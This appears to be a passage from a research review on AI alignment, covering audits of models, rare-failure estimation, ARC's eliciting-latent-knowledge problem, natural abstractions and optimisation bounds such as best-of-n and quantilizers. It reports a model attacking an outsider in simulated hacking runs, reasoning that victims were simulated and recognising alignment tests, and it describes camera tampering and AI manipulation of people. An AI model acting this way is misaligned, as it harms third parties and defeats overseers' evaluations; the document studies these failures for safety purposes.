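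So Mythos 5 could apply the concept of harm much as a person would, at least when answering a question, without acting on it. An auditor who only asked questions would have found good agreement about harm and drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's behaviour. Asking at the right moment could still have been useful, because the answers would have given warning of the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to motivated reasoning. For example, the model inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training to complete tasks causes this, but acknowledge their evidence is indirect.

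Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were 1%, 0.3% and zero. Zero failures across 100 scenarios is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. The newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

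A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or scope. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have succeeded.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily than it would in use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in one incident a model mistook real people for simulated ones. A search for failures should therefore count those that occur when the model suspects a test, although clean runs under the same suspicion add little support for a certificate.

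### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Direct sampling can't distinguish a failure rate of one in ten billion from a rate of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that can. They worked with three small transformers, of one, two and four layers, and generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. They used 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities and picked targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

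Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the test sample, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a word that occurs in one prompt in a million. A sampler that puts the word in half its prompts will produce about 500 failures in 1,000 runs. Each failure gets a weight equal to the prompt's real probability divided by its probability under the sampler, here 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. The weighted average is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. But if the sampler never finds the word, the estimate is zero.

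Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate without anyone having to find a failure. It splits the model's final internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that any first part can be combined with any second part. The 65,536 samples then provide about 4.3 billion combinations. If a failure requires an unusual value of both parts, and each occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the samples will contain six or seven of each but probably no input with both. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one in 100 million. If the unusual values tend to occur together, this estimate is far too low.

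Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

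Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine stages, each reached by a tenth of the samples that reached the one before. The method's estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but more scattered from one target to another. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor concerned about catastrophes may prefer extrapolation because it tends to overestimate.

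Wu and Hilton also describe how such estimates might expose a model that behaves well only when it classifies its input as coming from training. An auditor would define a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure under it. If that chance is smaller than the probability of the least likely input, no input can cause a failure, so an average-case estimate could in principle provide a worst-case guarantee. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. If all were equally likely, the auditor would have to show that the probability of failure is below about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The experiments so far estimate probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹, and cover only single tokens from very small models.

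In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had the more modest aim of predicting from a small test whether a behaviour would appear in a large deployment. They used much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model's answers are partly random, so even a query that it refuses nearly every time has some probability of producing the bad behaviour. This "elicitation probability" is more informative about a query than a single harmless answer.

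Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the most dangerous queries roughly follow

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

with constants c and k that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1.7%. A developer could forecast trouble in this way without having seen a single failure.

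When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

An auditor can learn more from a test with no failures by using these forecasts than by using the 3/n rule, but the forecasts assume that the most dangerous queries continue a trend visible in milder ones. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase would show no such trend. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

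### A standard for models with arbitrary concepts

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) sets a much stricter standard than any of these methods meets. Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after a proposed series of actions, and a planner looks for actions after which the cameras will still show a diamond. Some of these actions put a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. In ARC's description, the predictor then has information about the tampering that the video doesn't show. The task is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal activity and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

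People can supply correct answers for situations they understand, but at least two kinds of reporter fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator puts what the predictor has represented about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply reliable answers for those cases. The two reporters therefore agree on the training distribution but may disagree completely on the inputs that matter. The planner makes those inputs more likely because it searches for anything that looks good on camera.

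ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward the reporter for answers that are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more truthful. This counterexample works when simulating a human is much simpler than translating from the predictor, so that training favours the simulator.

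Shared abstractions would make such cases less likely. If the predictor already had a variable for the diamond's location, translation could be as simple as finding and reading that variable, while the simulator would still have to model a person's beliefs. *Natural Latents* gives some reason to expect that the predictor's latents determine the location, if many separate observations reveal it. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the problem as one of the framework's main intended uses. It proposes looking for natural abstractions inside the predictor, on the hypothesis that these are what people recognise as things.

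ARC did not rely on different learners forming the same abstractions because it wanted a method that works in the worst case. It describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In its game, the breaker can choose any plausible predictor, including one with concepts that no human has, so a hypothesis about what most networks learn doesn't cover a breaker who picks an exception. Shlegeris's point about training suggests that requiring a worst-case method may be too demanding. An auditor searching for flaws could use a reporter that works on most predictors and exposes most tampering.

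Some of the problem would remain even if predictors had human concepts. "What a person watching this video would believe" is also a human concept, and a predictor trained on a world full of people might well have a variable for it. An auditor who found two variables that both matched the diamond's location on ordinary videos would need examples of tampering to tell them apart. The auditor could stage some, but only using tricks that people already understand.

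## Making a human concept the goal of an optimiser

If a network has its own variable for whether the diamond is safe, a designer could read that variable and also have a planner search for the actions that score best on it. The most ambitious use of shared abstractions would be to find the concept of human values that a model formed while learning to predict the world, and make that concept the planner's goal.

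### Alignment by default

Wentworth set out this proposal in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argued that a model can predict people well without representing their values in an identifiable way. A model that simulated every molecule in a crowd would contain all the information about what the people in it want, but nobody could point to the part that represents it. Yet networks trained for prediction often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a single direction in their activity, although trees, like human values, are messy products of evolution. Wentworth attributed this to "tree" being a natural abstraction. He expected human values to be one component of the abstraction "human", much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

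The next step is to train a second system on data about what people want, while giving it access to the predictive model. Such data is only ever a rough guide to people's values. Wentworth hoped that the second system would find it easier to use the ready-made concept of values than to work out how the data had come about. The data must be good enough to single out that concept, but noisy enough that the system can't do better by modelling the people who supplied it. He accepted that there may be no data that is both. (A system that did model those people would resemble the human simulator in ARC's report.)

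If the predictive model did have a simple representation of values, he gave this training a 10–20% chance of success. He thought the most likely failure was a system optimised to look as if it was working. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and his overall figure was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

A designer might instead skip the second round of training, find the representation by inspecting the network and use it directly. In 2024 Wentworth mentioned "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a different goal. But the right representation could be hard to find. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Leo Gao, who has studied the features inside GPT-4, described a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop". Most occurrences of "stop"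 didn't activate it, and it turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". A designer who labelled the neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used it as a goal, would have chosen nearly the opposite of what they intended.

### Whether values are shared abstractions

People care about friends, forests, pain and fairness, and a model may well share those concepts. It might still lack a concept of human values as a whole, which would include how people weigh such things against each other. Even a model that had this concept might not pursue what people value.

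Wentworth has since said that *Alignment By Default* did not separate the first two claims well. He endorses the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and with the claim read that way, he later raised his estimate from 70% to at least 85%. He is unsure whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. Two people can agree on what counts as privacy and safety and still disagree about security cameras.

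An online forum question, *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, argues for optimism about language models. People write so much about betrayal, fairness and kindness that a model could hardly predict internet text without learning these concepts, about as fuzzily as people do. The questioner accepts that a model might also learn abstractions like "pretend to be honorable while amassing power", but doubts that training would favour them, because ordinary honour is much more common in the data. This is a good reason to expect a model to learn the concept of honour, but a weaker reason to expect honour to guide it in unusual situations, where the two abstractions lead to different actions and the data contains few examples.

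One reader of Wentworth's 2024 post objected that what people say they value is often very different from what they pursue. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent both, since people's descriptions of themselves affect what they do. That seems right, but a designer would then have to choose between two human concepts. The reader also argued that neither is coherent enough to extend far beyond the circumstances people have lived in. If so, a translation would have no exact human answer to match in the situations a powerful optimiser might create.

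### What selection does to a small average error

Suppose a model uses its concept of human values to rate every plan from 0 to 1, and define the error as the distance between this rating and the plan's true value to people. Designers check the ratings on plans drawn from a reference distribution, such as plans that human planners propose, and find a mean error of 0.0001. A monitor that only rates plans as they arrive would have about the same mean error.

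An optimiser chooses plans by their ratings, so it is more likely to choose a plan that is overrated. The plans it chooses are therefore a sample biased towards overrated plans.

In the simplest case the optimiser draws n plans from the reference distribution and takes the one with the highest rating. It can choose a particular plan y only if y is among the n draws. If y has probability p(y) on each draw, the chance that it appears at all is at most n × p(y). Best-of-n selection therefore makes no plan more than n times as likely as before, and by the bounded-shift inequality

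expected error of the chosen plan ≤ n × mean error.

For n = 100 the limit is 0.01, which might be acceptable. For n = 10,000 it is 1, which is uninformative because no error can be larger than 1.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of choosing y when no two plans have the same rating. Let F be the chance that a random plan is rated no higher than y, and G the chance that it is rated strictly lower, so that F − G = p(y). The probability is

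Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

The second bracket has n terms, each at most 1, which again gives the limit of n × p(y). The terms are close to 1 only when y is near the top of the ranking, so the increase in probability goes to the plans with the best ratings.

A more careful calculation lowers the limit on the expected error to 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is still 63% for n = 10,000. Errors this large can occur if one plan in 10,000 is worthless but has a perfect rating, and the model rates all the other plans correctly and below 1. The mean error is then 0.0001, as the designers found, but the highest-rated plan is worthless about 1% of the time when chosen from 100 plans, 63% of the time from 10,000, and more than 99% of the time from 50,000.

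Researchers often use the KL divergence from a system's original distribution to measure how far selection has moved it. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, going from 10,000 draws to 50,000 makes a worthless choice almost certain, but it raises this limit only from 8.2 to 9.8 nats.

Best-of-n is a fairly mild form of optimisation. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it can return only what the original system could produce, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws. A planner that builds its options step by step may reach plans that had zero probability in the reference distribution, and a small average error over that distribution does not limit the error on those plans. The searches for metamers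 worked this way.

A cleverer way of using the ratings can't fully solve the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that designers know only the mean squared error ε² of the ratings on a language model's own responses. They compare any method of choosing responses with some better policy, and define C as the average factor by which that policy raises the probability of the responses it gives. For any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there are cases consistent with what the designers know in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

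¼ × √(C × ε²).

If the typical error is 0.01 (so ε² is 0.0001) and C is 10,000, the shortfall is 0.25. When Huang and colleagues ran experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of draws and then fell, while the ratings kept rising. They also designed a method that stops optimising for higher ratings beyond a set point, and proved that extra draws don't make its results worse.

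### Choosing at random among the best

A designer can also limit the optimisation directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", which ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. The base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

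No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, by any measure that is never negative. Each action's contribution to the expected cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If people acting normally would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in ten million decisions. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are disastrous, and the AI doesn't have to share anyone's concept of disaster. The guarantee would hold even if the ratings came from an alien concept, although the quantilizer would then be of little use.

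According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same guarantee as a quantilizer does better by the ratings. If a strategy made one action more than 1/q times as likely, all the harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Within this limit, a strategy does best by making the top-rated actions 1/q times as likely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) contains a matching result for language models. Best-of-n with n = 100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both make options at most 100 times as likely, but the quantilizer's choice outranks a random option 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-n.

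Both methods rely on the base distribution being safe on average, and on the options coming from the distribution on which the error or harm was measured. MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Large harms and benefits may cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

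The base distribution must also contain good options often enough to find them, because the quantilizer's limit on rare disasters also applies to rare successes. If a person would think of a certain cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would propose it at most once in ten billion.

Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI also acknowledges. Suppose an AI makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and one particular sequence of answers is disastrous. If the base distribution picks each answer by tossing a coin, that sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that treats each choice separately always gives the higher-rated answer. If the disastrous sequence consists of those answers, it is certain to occur, even though no single answer has become more than twice as likely. Treating all 20 choices as one decision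 would limit the chance of disaster to about two in a million, but the AI would have to evaluate whole sequences in advance.

### Whether small errors are fatal

Wentworth and Yudkowsky are mostly concerned with much stronger optimisers than these. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what Wentworth would expect if natural abstraction failed. A superhuman AI with the goal of keeping humans around would have its own concept of "humans", and would replace people with something that fitted this concept but took fewer resources. The goal would stop protecting people as soon as the AI optimised hard enough to reach a case where its concept no longer matched ours. On that assumption, Wentworth finds a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% probability. This is a different estimate from the 10–20% of 2020, which was about training and assumed a simple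 representation of values.

Wentworth expects most human concepts to have a translation that is robust and not very long. The length matters because people have to convey the translation to the AI. Picking one of a thousand ready-made concepts takes about ten bits, whereas people would have to get almost all of a million-bit translation right. But a short translation can also be wrong in places. The theorem about natural latents bounds an average error when its conditions hold only approximately, so it can't establish that the translation is right in the cases a strong optimiser looks for.

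Whether small errors are fatal depends on what "small" means. If every plan's rating is within 0.0001 of its true value, the top-rated plan is at most 0.0002 worse than the best plan, however many plans the optimiser considers, because the top-rated plan can be overrated by at most 0.0001 and the best plan underrated by at most 0.0001. Small errors can therefore be ruinous only when they are small on average but large for some plans. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires large errors that the optimiser can reach. Wentworth's robust translation would have to exclude such errors, which is a worst-case claim.

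Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more graded than the 2022 list Wentworth had quoted, which described "utterly alien" minds. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well for purely predictive matters, such as electrons, less well for what one can do with things, and much less well for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He thinks human values and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) are both heavily reflective.

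Wentworth agrees that much of what people value is reflective, such as being happy or having some control over their own future. Bushnaq argued that an AI that has to predict people will need to represent their internal states anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would lack these concepts, at least if it spends much of its effort predicting people, but it doesn't settle how accurate the concepts would be in unfamiliar cases. Another commenter thought that awe and laughter might be natural only to minds built like ours, and that an AI might model them quite differently.

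Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any intended goal, even when an adequate translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. So even if Wentworth is right about concepts, both think that building an AI that pursues them would take something more.

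### Predicting approval and pursuing it

Several commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought the worry about alien concepts was overstated, because a capable AI could predict what people would say. Ozzie Gooen suggested that if an AI were told to improve a company in ways its owners would accept, it could work out what the owners would count as "the company" and as "accepting".

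Vojta Kovařík replied that predicting how people would judge an outcome is different from wanting outcomes they would judge to be good. Almost any capable AI has a use for such predictions, if only to manipulate people. Claude Mythos 5 showed this difference in the replayed hacking test, where it carried out attacks it could recognise as harmful.

The commenter dxu argued that the prediction of human approval may itself fail when no human is present. Suppose an AI models the world as quantum fields and has learned to bring about approval from a human overseer. While the overseer is present, the AI is predicting a real physical system and will be right. Once the overseer is gone, "would a human accept this?" refers only to something in the AI's own model, which may have matched the overseer's reactions for accidental reasons.

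Ebenezer Dukakis answered that this is an ordinary failure to generalise, and that developers test for such failures on held-out data. But dxu pointed out that held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its accidental patterns. Such tests can't cover the cases in dispute, which arise only once the system is deployed.

Nora Belrose, another commenter, would drop the natural abstraction hypothesis. She isn't sure what it would mean for it to be true or false. She would prefer to ask directly how likely AI systems are to generalise catastrophically, and she sees no reason to think they will. Behaviour is easier to test than concepts, and a system could behave well using concepts that no human has. But her question also has an average-case and a worst-case version. Good behaviour on new inputs is evidence about how a system will behave on similar inputs,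 but an optimiser may produce different ones.

### Whether safety requires exact agreement

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) questions whether designers need an AI that is safe under extreme optimisation. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith grants that extreme optimisation for long-term values that aren't exactly right would produce a world with almost no value to people, and that current techniques probably can't get such values exactly right. This rules out what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people could safely allow to optimise the future without being able to correct it.

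Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that follows instructions and refuses to take "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The refusal should depend on the action itself, so an agent that refuses to lie won't tell a lie even to prevent five later ones. It isn't maximising a quantity, so it has no incentive to seek out the strangest cases its concept of lying covers. Its concepts can be alien as long as it refuses on every dangerous input it actually meets, and developers can reduce the number of such inputs by restricting what it can do. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use despite adversarial examples.

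This is still a worst-case requirement, but over a much smaller set of inputs. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty that some of these AIs will have instructions to achieve long-term results, and will search for ways to achieve them that their prohibitions don't cover.

Suppose an AI has to make money legally. It rejects the plans that its concept of law classifies as illegal, and picks the most profitable of the 10,000 that remain. Each of these has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal. If illegal plans are no more profitable than legal ones, the AI will choose one about 0.01% of the time. If they are always more profitable, it will choose one 63% of the time, as often as in the earlier example. Overrating a plan always makes it more likely to be chosen when the concept is the goal, but when the concept is only a filter, a mistake has this effect only if breaking the rule helps achieve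 the goal. This suggests that filters are safer for some tasks than for others.

Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He wrote in November 2025 that AIs had misbehaved mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task. The Mythos 5 attack in July 2026 fits that description, and nothing about it suggests an alien concept of harm. But it was a failure of the kind of refusal he wants to rely on. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power, and hopes that less capable AIs can help people find a better arrangement before that becomes necessary.
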